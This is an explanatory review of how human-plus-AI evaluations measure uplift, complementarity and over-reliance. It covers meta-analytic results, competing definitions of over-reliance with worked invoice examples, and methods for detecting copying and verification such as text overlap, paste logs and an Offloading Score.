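# Over-reliance and fallback behaviour in human-AI evaluation benchmarks

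## What a human-plus-AI evaluation compares

In a human-plus-AI evaluation, people work through a set of tasks with access to an AI system, and evaluators mark what the people submit. These evaluations grew out of benchmarks, the standard way to measure AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks, usually without human help, and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a typical benchmark.

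Testing a model by itself is cheap and easy to repeat, but the score can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use the model. Most people who use AI ask a question, read the reply, perhaps ask again and then decide what to do with the answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to compare two language models alone, people alone, and people chatting with one of the models. The models' accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 667 of these people. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%, a gap of 32 points. Yet people gained about 24 points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama, and the uncertainty ranges around the two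 gains overlapped.

### The case for testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that machine learning researchers should run many more tests of this sort, which they call centaur evaluations. (In chess, a centaur is a person playing with a computer's help.) They reason that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, so joint tests would push them towards systems that help people, whereas tests of AI alone favour systems that replace people. They also argue that qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability (how well a person can understand what a system is doing) are hard to measure without a person in the test. They add that joint tasks can be harder and more realistic than exam questions, on which strong models soon all score near the top.

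One can accept some of these reasons without the others. The first depends on a view about what AI should do to human work, while the second applies to anyone who wants to know whether a tool is useful. The third holds only for tasks that the AI cannot already finish by itself. On other tasks, a participant may simply paste the AI's answer, so the joint test is no harder than an ordinary benchmark.

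The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what the designers of such a test must decide: who the participants are and what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result, including any limits on time and computing. According to the page, such tests are rare because human studies cost money and are harder to reproduce, and because many machine learning teams have little experience running them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* and respond to the cost objection by proposing three tiers of testing: quick tests of the model alone for screening, simulated users for trying out designs, and real participants only for systems close to release.

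Experiments with simulated users give some reason to think that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), models either did seven work tasks directly or wrote guidance for a weaker model that then did them. On five of the seven, the model that did the task best was not the one whose guidance helped most. This result is only suggestive about people, because the weaker model stood in for a human worker.

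### Three conditions and two differences

A full evaluation has three conditions. People do the tasks without AI, the AI does them alone, and people do them with the AI. The second condition gives the AI-alone score, and the third gives the human-plus-AI score.

Uplift is the human-plus-AI score minus the score of people without AI. It answers the question of someone who is going to employ people anyway and wonders whether to give them the tool. Complementarity means that the human-plus-AI score is above both of the others, so the relevant difference is with the better of the two. That matters to someone who could also let the AI do the job alone. If H, A and T stand for the scores of people alone, the AI alone and people with AI, then

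uplift = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, A)

A complementarity below zero means that the person or the AI would have done better alone.

Cabrera and colleagues asked participants to sort fake hotel reviews from real ones, with or without seeing an AI's prediction, and to classify pictures of birds in a parallel task. The table compares results from both tasks with those from *CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025). All figures are percentages of correct answers or solved tasks, and differences are in percentage points.

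| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Coding tasks built to need both | 18.9 | 0.7 | 31.1 | +12.2 | +12.2 |

The hotel reviews show the largest uplift of the three and the only negative complementarity. Participants would have scored four points higher by copying every AI prediction, but an evaluator who left out the AI-alone condition would have reported a success.

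Uplift and complementarity are equal when people outperform the AI. When the AI is stronger, complementarity equals uplift minus the AI's lead over people, which for the reviews is 14 − 18 = −4. A better model can therefore raise uplift but lower complementarity if the team's performance improves by less than the model's. In chess, according to the forum post *cyborg evals*, players with a program beat programs alone from 2005 to 2007, but the human partner has added nothing since 2017.

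Some evaluations find positive complementarity, where people and AI together outscore the better of the two alone, and this depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Luo and colleagues kept a coding problem only if one common model solved at most 5% of its variants and each of several leading models solved at most 10%, so the AI-alone score was near zero by design. In an experiment on ordering stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a score of 0.534 for people working with a language model and 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10%. Such gains are possible because people and models err on different items, and because together they may reach an answer that neither had proposed.

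Researchers have not settled on terms for these comparisons. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "synergy" and "complementarity" interchangeably and call an improvement over people alone "human augmentation". The use of "uplift" is even less consistent, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting examples. The research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for studies of how AI might help people do harm, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means changes between versions of a model.

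The conditions are harder to keep separate in practice than in the formulas. Even in the "AI alone" condition, someone has to write the prompt and set up the software around the model, and a better set-up may raise the score that people with AI have to beat. The people-alone condition fails if participants secretly use AI, and it is becoming hard to run with programmers at all. The same forum post quotes a February 2026 update from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 30% to 50% of surveyed developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. That would measure the value of the newer model, but not what either model adds to unaided work.

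### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so that tests with different scales could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

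Human-AI combinations were compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. The average effect was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced text, images or other open-ended content. Only 34 comparisons came from creation tasks, and the interval around their average ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger (p = 0.006).

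The relative strength of the people and the AI mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own, but they did not measure these judgements.

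These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older predictive systems that offered a recommendation without conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and code the studies, which yielded 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern was the same: human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten included the AI alone. The rest cannot show whether the combination was better than the AI by itself.

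Both averages probably describe people who are fairly new to the particular AI they were using, and neither is a fixed limit on what people can do with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, so most participants had little chance to discover where the AI was weak. Comparisons with such feedback were 0.34 higher on the same scale, but the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero, and no experiment had deliberately varied feedback.

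### Two identical answers

All of these figures are averages over the answers people submitted. Suppose one item is to find the total of an invoice after a discount, and the AI correctly answers 1,140 dollars. One participant works out the total on paper, also gets 1,140, and submits it. Another pastes the question into the chat window and copies the reply. The evaluators mark both right. On the next invoice, the AI subtracts the discount twice. The first participant catches the mistake, and the second submits it. Their scores differ only on items the AI gets wrong, which may be very few if the model is good.

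Exams that allow calculators or open books have a milder version of this problem, because students still have to work out which sum to do or how to apply what is in the book. An AI assistant can often do the whole task. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call a person who submits the AI's answer unchanged a "copier" and point out that a copier may score as well as a skilled user, in which case the test has measured the AI.

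Verbatim acceptance means handing in the AI's output with little or no change, whether or not anyone checked it. Verification is any act that tests the output against something else, such as a source, a trial run of a piece of code or one's own solution. Both participants in the example accepted the AI's output verbatim on the first invoice, but only the first participant verified it. Reading a reply and finding that it sounds right does not count as verification. Asking the same AI whether it is sure is a doubtful case, because the second reply may repeat the first one's mistake.

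Editing means changing the AI's output before submitting it. An edit is weak evidence that the person checked the output. It may correct an error found through verification, as on the second invoice, but people also edit to shorten a text or make it sound like their own, and some edits turn a right answer into a wrong one. Peh and colleagues count purely mechanical edits among the low-effort strategies available to someone without the skill under test.

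Fallback is submitting the AI's answer by default because one cannot or will not do the task oneself. Unlike verbatim acceptance, it is defined by the participant's reason. If the second participant pasted the answer because he did not know how to apply a discount, or could not be bothered, that was fallback. If he had tried the AI on dozens of invoices and decided that it was more reliable than he was, his submission would look the same but would be based on a judgement about the AI. Neither case would be over-reliance on the first invoice, where the AI was right, because over-reliance in its plainest sense means following the AI when it is wrong.

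The average result of a whole study can hide the same difference. Riedl and Weidmann compared the chat data with an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not talk to it. In both datasets, people with AI did better on average than either people or the AI alone. But in the earlier experiment, people with AI did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong, and nearly all of their gain came from following the AI when it was right. In the chat data, people improved on their unaided scores even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Copying the AI's usual answer would not explain that improvement, but people need not have been checking the AI's answers either, since a model that fails on a question as written may succeed once a person rephrases it.

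## When accepting an AI's answer counts as over-reliance

Most researchers would agree that over-reliance means following an AI when one should not, but they disagree about how to identify it. Some check whether the AI was wrong, and others check whether the person abandoned a correct answer to follow its advice. A third group considers whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could see at the time. The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. In the worked example below, one participant's answers to 100 questions give an over-reliance rate of 70% on one definition and 40% on another.

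### Trust, reliance and under-reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who trusts an adviser may turn down a particular piece of advice.

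Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for records of what people did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so more trust was not simply better or worse.

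Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. The same person can make both errors, because they happen on different items. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. A count of how often people agree with the AI does not show either rate. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported such a count.

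### Counting the wrong answers people accept

The simplest definition looks only at the items the AI gets wrong:

over-reliance = wrong AI answers the person accepts ÷ all wrong AI answers

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person agrees with. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with an AI suggesting one. In the easier versions, each participant saw 30 mazes and the AI was wrong on six, so agreeing with one more wrong answer raised a participant's rate by about 17 percentage points.

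The task had four exits partly to reduce chance agreement with the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would still pick the wrong exit it suggested 25% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a guesser would match the AI's wrong answer 50% of the time, so a 50% rate of agreement with wrong answers may involve no reliance at all.

To calculate this rate, an evaluator needs only the AI's answers, the person's final answers and the answer key, so it suits almost any test. It is not quite the reverse of the correction rate, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then give a different wrong answer.

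Schemmer and colleagues object that the rate combines cases where the AI led the person to abandon a right answer with cases where it confirmed a mistake the person would have made anyway. They consider the difference important ethically as well as statistically.

### Comparing answers before and after the advice

To separate these situations, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice and then let the person revise it. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They drop the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whom the person was relying on. Two ratios cover the rest:

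relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose a participant has to say whether each of 100 invoices contains an error. She answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again.

| First answer | AI's answer | Invoices | Final answer |
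|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Kept on all 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched on 27, kept on 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switched on 4, kept on 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept on all 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Subtracting each from 100% gives her under-reliance (10%) and her over-reliance (40%). Under the outcome definition, her over-reliance is 70%, because her final answer matched the AI's on 14 of the 20 invoices it got wrong. The ten mistakes that she and the AI shared account for the whole difference.

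She also gets 83 answers right, compared with 60 on her own and 80 for the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result, which section one called complementarity. By their definition, she relied on the AI appropriately overall, even though she over-relied on it for four invoices.

In a test of the measure, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%, so people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 39% but did not clearly change relative self-reliance.

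Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may have contributed to this stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may give the advice less weight than people who see it at once, and that answering alone first may reduce over-reliance. A benchmark that requires a first answer may therefore reduce the copying it is meant to measure. An open-ended chat may also have no natural moment to ask for a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting it from the work of people who did the task without AI, though that too is an approximation.

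### Comparing a person with a rational decision-maker

Both measures depend on whether the AI turned out to be right, which can be a matter of luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications on which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By these measures, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the applications apart. The paper proposes judging the strategy instead, so that accepting the AI's answer is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would alone.

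Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a calculation. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI on items where the person's own answer is different:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

In the invoice example, the participant and the AI disagreed on 40 invoices and she followed the AI on 31 of them, so her reliance level is 77.5%. A four-step comparison with an imaginary rational decision-maker shows whether that is too high.

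1. Find the baseline, which is the better of always using one's own answer and always using the AI's. Here it is 80, the AI's score.
2. Find the rational benchmark. The rational decision-maker sees everything the participant saw: the invoice, both answers and any explanation. She does not know the truth, but she knows how often each source is right in cases that look like this one, and she picks the better bet. Suppose 28 of the 40 disagreements concern domestic invoices, where the AI is right 27 times, and 12 concern invoices in a foreign currency, where it is right only 3 times. She follows the AI on all the domestic invoices and overrules it on all the foreign ones. That gives 27 + 9 = 36 right answers, plus the 50 on which both sources were right, for a score of 86. Her reliance level, 28 ÷ 40 or 70%, is the appropriate one. The participant's level is higher, so she over-relies.
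3. Make the rational decision-maker follow the AI as often as the participant did, on 31 invoices. She has to add three foreign ones, and her expected score falls to 84.5.
4. Divide up the loss. The possible gain over the baseline is 86 − 80 = 6 points. Relying too much accounts for 86 − 84.5 = 1.5 points, or 25% of the possible gain. The participant scored 83, so another 1.5 points, also 25%, went because she followed the AI on the wrong invoices. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss.

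A person could follow the AI on exactly 28 of the 40 invoices and still choose the wrong 28. On this definition she would not be over-relying, but her discrimination loss would be large. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the US law school admission test questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, but showing them where it tends to fail might have helped.

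The benchmark is the weak point because it depends on which cases count as similar. If every invoice is treated as unique, the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows which source is right each time, and the benchmark in the example rises from 86 to 90. This problem is hard to avoid with long texts, since no two are the same. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating every item as unique and a lower bound by grouping similar items. They report that their conclusions held under both.

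### Four hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases that an evaluation with free access to AI is likely to produce.

| What the participant did | Wrong answers accepted | Switches after a first answer | Rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted a right answer unread | Not over-reliance | Not over-reliance; no ratio without a first answer | Raises the reliance level if the participant's own answer would have differed |
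| Pasted a right answer after checking it | Not over-reliance | Same as above | Same as above |
| Accepted a wrong answer after a sincere check that failed | Over-reliance | Over-reliance only if the first answer was right | A mistake only if the visible signs favoured the participant's own answer |
| Edited a right answer into a wrong one | Under-reliance | Under-reliance only if the participant went back to a wrong first answer | Outside the framework unless the edit restored the participant's own answer |

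None of the definitions distinguishes between people who paste a correct AI answer without reading it and people who check it first. This is a serious gap for an evaluator who wants to know what people contribute. Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own view and consult the AI's answer before deciding, and they warn that measurements of reliance are inaccurate when people do not.

Some researchers look instead at how people reach their answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticises outcome measures for ignoring this process. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, each user can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. The study treats a population's shift from verifying to unchecked acceptance as collective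 over-reliance. On this view, pasting answers unread is a problem even when the answers are right, but detecting it takes evidence beyond the answers, such as records of what people did on screen.

The definitions disagree most when a participant checks the AI's answer but misses the error. Suppose she recalculates an invoice and makes the same mistake as the AI. Under the outcome definition, she has over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the case if she had recorded the same wrong answer before seeing the advice, since the AI only confirmed her mistake. For Guo and colleagues, whether she over-relied depends on the kind of invoice. If it was domestic, she did not, because the rational decision-maker would also have accepted the AI's answer.

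Raees and Papangelis found the same split in the literature. When a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, one school calls it over-reliance and another does not classify it. A third, which looks at how the AI influences the person, calls it "detrimental reliance". It seems misleading to call someone over-reliant if they made a real effort to check the answer. Saying that they "accepted a wrong answer" is more accurate and doesn't assume a reason.

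Editing a correct AI answer into a wrong one is not over-reliance under any of the three definitions. Under-reliance is also a poor label, because the participant may have believed the AI and introduced the mistake while shortening its text. Longer answers are harder to classify as accepted or rejected. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly right, so a person may keep a false sentence and make a true one false in the same edit.

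### Can it be rational to accept without checking?

Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI seems sensible, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

The general argument for accepting the AI's answers has three premises: the AI is more accurate than the person on the items in question, the person can't easily tell which of its answers are wrong, and checking them would take more effort than preventing the mistakes is worth. The second premise holds if the AI's errors are random. In that case, as Schemmer and colleagues note, anyone who cares only about performance should always follow whichever party is more accurate. If the errors have a pattern, such as the AI's trouble with foreign currency, people can do better by judging case by case.

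Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the third premise a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain from a check is

(1 − a) × d × (V × h − c)

The expected gain from checking an AI's answer, before subtracting the time and effort of the check, is (1 − *a*) × *d* × (*hV* − *c*). Here *a* is the AI's chance of being right, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error, *h* is the person's chance of getting the answer right after catching an error, *V* is the value to the person of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* is the time and effort of redoing the task, in the same units as *V*. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the check catches 80% of its errors, the person then succeeds 90% of the time, *V* is 10 and *c* is 1, the gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × (9 − 1) = 0.32. Checking is not worthwhile if it takes more than 0.32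 units of time and effort. With an AI that is right only 80% of the time, that limit rises to 1.28. People therefore have less reason to check as the AI improves.

In this model, workers can stop checking the AI's answers without being biased or mistaken about the AI, even when it is less accurate than they are. In one example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, yet workers who find the task laborious and are poor at catching errors still do best for themselves by giving the task to the AI and not checking the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues also see over-reliance as a strategic choice about effort. This view is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim and colleagues' observation that definitions across disciplines treat over-reliance as typically unintentional.

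Skipping a check may be rational for an employee but bad for whoever bears the cost of mistakes. If a right answer is worth 100 to the firm and 10 to the employee, checking the 95% accurate AI is worth 3.56 to the firm and 0.32 to the employee. If the check costs 1, the employee will skip it even though the firm would benefit from it. Participants in experiments often have very little at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 5.83 euros for taking part and 12 cents for each correct answer, so skipping a check may have been reasonable in the study but would be reckless in a job where errors are expensive. The framework of Guo and colleagues lets evaluators choose the payoffs, so it can handle unequal costs if they don't treat every error as equal.

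The argument is also of little use when an evaluation is meant to find out whether people catch the AI's errors. Accepting every answer may be the participant's best strategy, but the evaluator then learns nothing about human review. The AI's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on the items where review matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI was right on only 46 of 122 items on which it had low confidence. Showing people its top two answers helped on those 46 but produced no meaningful gain on the other 76.

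Finally, people often do not know how accurate the AI is. In the simulation study, users learn its true accuracy only when they verify its answers, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression. Someone who never checks therefore has no good way to find out whether not checking is justified. Huang and colleagues show that workers who overestimate the AI hand over more tasks unchecked, which makes the institution worse off in more cases.

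The design of a test can make this worse. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that it was right on exactly half, and they did not give participants an accuracy figure. Anyone who had known the general figure and sensibly followed the AI every time would have scored 50% and accepted every wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem. In their easier mazes, participants first practised on ten with the AI and got immediate feedback. The AI was wrong on two of the ten, the same proportion as in the test.

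## How acceptance, checking and editing are detected

A submission rarely shows how the participant worked, so evaluators can compare it with the AI's output, log what participants do on screen, or plant mistakes in the output and count how many remain in the submission. Most of these methods measure copying far better than they measure checking.

| Instrument | What it records | How it can mislead |
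|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Similarity between the submission and the AI's output | People who answer the same question write similar things anyway |
| Paste events | When someone pastes text, and how much | Retyped text leaves no paste, and a pasted block may be only a first draft |
| Time from output to submission | How long the person had for a check | Reading, thinking and leaving the room look alike |
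| Prompts | How often the person asked the AI something, and what for | A follow-up question may be a challenge or a request for more text to copy |
| Lookups | Searches and visits to other pages | Checks from memory, on paper or on a phone leave no trace |
| Seeded errors | Which planted mistakes remain in the submission | A check that failed looks like no check at all |

### How much of the AI's text people keep

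Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave marketers, managers and other professionals two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a random half use ChatGPT on the second. In the March 2023 working paper, 68% of participants with access reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. In the later version, 33% reported doing so, and a further 53% reported editing before they submitted. The main text does not explain the change, so the later figures are safer to use.

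Editing seems to have done little to improve grades. Noy and Zhang saved a snapshot of each participant's text every minute. People who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after a large block of text appeared, and most of their changes were superficial, such as replacing a placeholder or moving a sentence. Those who stayed active longer got no better grades. As a group, ChatGPT users scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT output marked by the same graders. But the tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not demand precise factual accuracy, so a careful editor had little to correct. The result may not apply to work in which the AI makes serious mistakes.

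A low edit count also does not show whether someone read the text carefully. Someone who read every line of the press release and found nothing to change would make no edits, just like someone who read none of it.

Evaluators can calculate how similar a submission is to the AI's output instead of asking people whether they edited it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) did this for 47 people who each wrote two pieces about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. It also compared the unaided pieces with the suggestion that other participants had seen, which gave a baseline for how similar the texts are when nobody copies.

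| Measure | What it compares | Without suggestion | With suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | Words together with their grammatical class | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | Numerical representations of the texts from a language model | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

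In the third row, people who never saw the suggestion still scored 0.642 for similarity of meaning, because they were writing about the same story. Seeing it added only 0.034, which could be chance (p = 0.086). Without the baseline, the score would look like heavy copying. The evidence for the other three increases is stronger (p = 0.004 to 0.050), but Welzel and Vincent ran many related tests and treat them all as exploratory. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where participants saw a complete answer. In the creative task they saw only bullet points, and only the match in sentiment clearly rose.

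These scores show influence rather than over-reliance, because the researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and participants had no wrong answers to accept. Overlap can also miss the changes that matter most. The study's word measure counts only strings of letters, so correcting an invoice total from $1,040 to $1,140 would appear as no change. Participants can also easily borrow ideas without borrowing words. Of the 37 responses that reported using the suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned its wording.

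A high overlap between a person's answer and the AI's text is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also knows how often the AI was right. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the work was inside what they call the frontier, meaning that the model could do it well, and one task was outside. Consultants with AI did better than those without it on the work inside the frontier and worse on the task outside. The researchers also measured how much of the AI's text people retained. Retaining nearly all of it may be sensible for work inside the frontier, but for work outside, it passes on the model's mistakes.

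### What prompts, pauses and lookups reveal

Several members of the Boston Consulting Group team later sorted consultants by how they had worked with the model. Centaurs keep some parts of the task for themselves and give the rest to the AI, cyborgs go back and forth with the AI throughout, and self-automators hand over the whole task and contribute little of their own. (This use of "centaur" is narrower than in "centaur evaluations".) A cyborg and a self-automator might submit equal amounts of AI text, but their prompt logs would look quite different.

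Counting prompts is a cruder method. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, asked 360 people at a laboratory in Venice to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it by thought alone. A random 212 of them had access to ChatGPT, and four outside raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10. People who used ChatGPT scored about 0.4 points higher than people without access, after adjustment for text length and a few personal characteristics. People who had access but sent no prompts scored no higher than people without access.

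Atzori and colleagues then fitted a curve to the number of queries, *q*, among the participants with access. The part of the predicted score that depends on *q* is

0.267*q* − 0.017*q*²

which peaks at 0.267 ÷ (2 × 0.017), or about eight queries. This isn't good evidence that eight is the right number. Participants chose how many queries to send, so those who sent more may have been keener to begin with. The average was only about three, so relatively few people can have been near the peak, and a curve of this form has to bend somewhere.

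Atzori and colleagues consider the pattern inconsistent with simple copying and pasting, since a copier would need only one query. Their own overlap measure makes this less convincing, because texts closer to the AI's wording scored higher, by roughly 0.9 points between no overlap and complete overlap. Participants who asked the AI for an idea also did better, but mostly because they then used more of its language. Someone can send several prompts to get a better text and then copy it. As in the ChatGPT experiment, raters judged the quality of prose and had no false claims to penalise, so heavy borrowing carried little risk.

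What people ask an AI is more informative than how often they ask, because a request to "write this for me" hands over more of the task than a request to explain one step. Atzori and colleagues used a language model to separate requests for ideas from requests for refinement. However, requests show what participants wanted from the AI but not what they did with its replies.

The time between AI text appearing and a participant submitting it has a similar limitation. A short interval can rule out a careful check, since nobody can properly read 600 words in ten seconds. But a participant who takes ten minutes may have read the text twice or done something else, so a long interval doesn't establish that they checked it.

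Paste events help to show when that interval starts. Noy and Zhang had to infer this from a sudden jump in the amount of text between snapshots. Pastes can also reveal the use of outside tools. Welzel and Vincent told participants to use only the suggestion on screen, and checked pasted text and completion times for signs of other models. They removed seven of 54 participants on these grounds, probably including some of the heaviest copiers (a later section covers such exclusions).

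Lookups are the closest thing to a direct record of verification. They are most useful when the answer depends on outside facts, such as a museum's opening hours, because a person who never opened another source probably did not check. People can check a sum or a common-sense answer in their heads, which leaves no record. Even a visit to the right page does not prove that the person verified the answer, since they may have misread the page or found nothing relevant.

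### Estimating how much work the AI took over

Instead of counting single actions, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much of the whole task a person handed to the AI. The calculation compares what the person did with an imagined version of the same work without AI:

1. Software turns a recording of keystrokes, clicks and screenshots into a sequence of *n* steps, each with its own small goal, such as fixing one feature of a program.
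2. A language model identifies the steps in which the person used AI.
3. The model replaces each of these with the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same goal unaided. The resulting counterfactual workflow has *m* steps.
4. The Offloading Score is the share of steps saved, (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

Suppose a developer finishes a small program in 10 steps, two of them with AI. If those two would have taken six and four steps by hand, the counterfactual workflow has 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 steps. That is eight more than the actual workflow, so the score is 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44. If the developer then spends five more steps testing the code without AI, both workflows grow by five steps and the score falls to 8 ÷ 23, or 0.35. Verification lowers the score, as it should, but five steps spent adjusting the colours would lower it by the same amount.

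To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average Offloading Score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, at 15.2% against 5.2%, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups.

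Developers in the one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly more often than those in the four-hour group (25.6% of labelled interactions versus 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% versus 22.8%).

It is less clear that the counterfactual workflow is worth the extra work, because a simpler measure from the same recordings, the share of steps that involved AI, also separated the two groups (16.4% and 9.7%, p = 0.03). The counterfactual is a language model's guess at how an average person would have done the task, although human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of its steps as at least moderately plausible. An average person may not represent an expert who would have needed two steps, or a beginner who could not have done the task at all.

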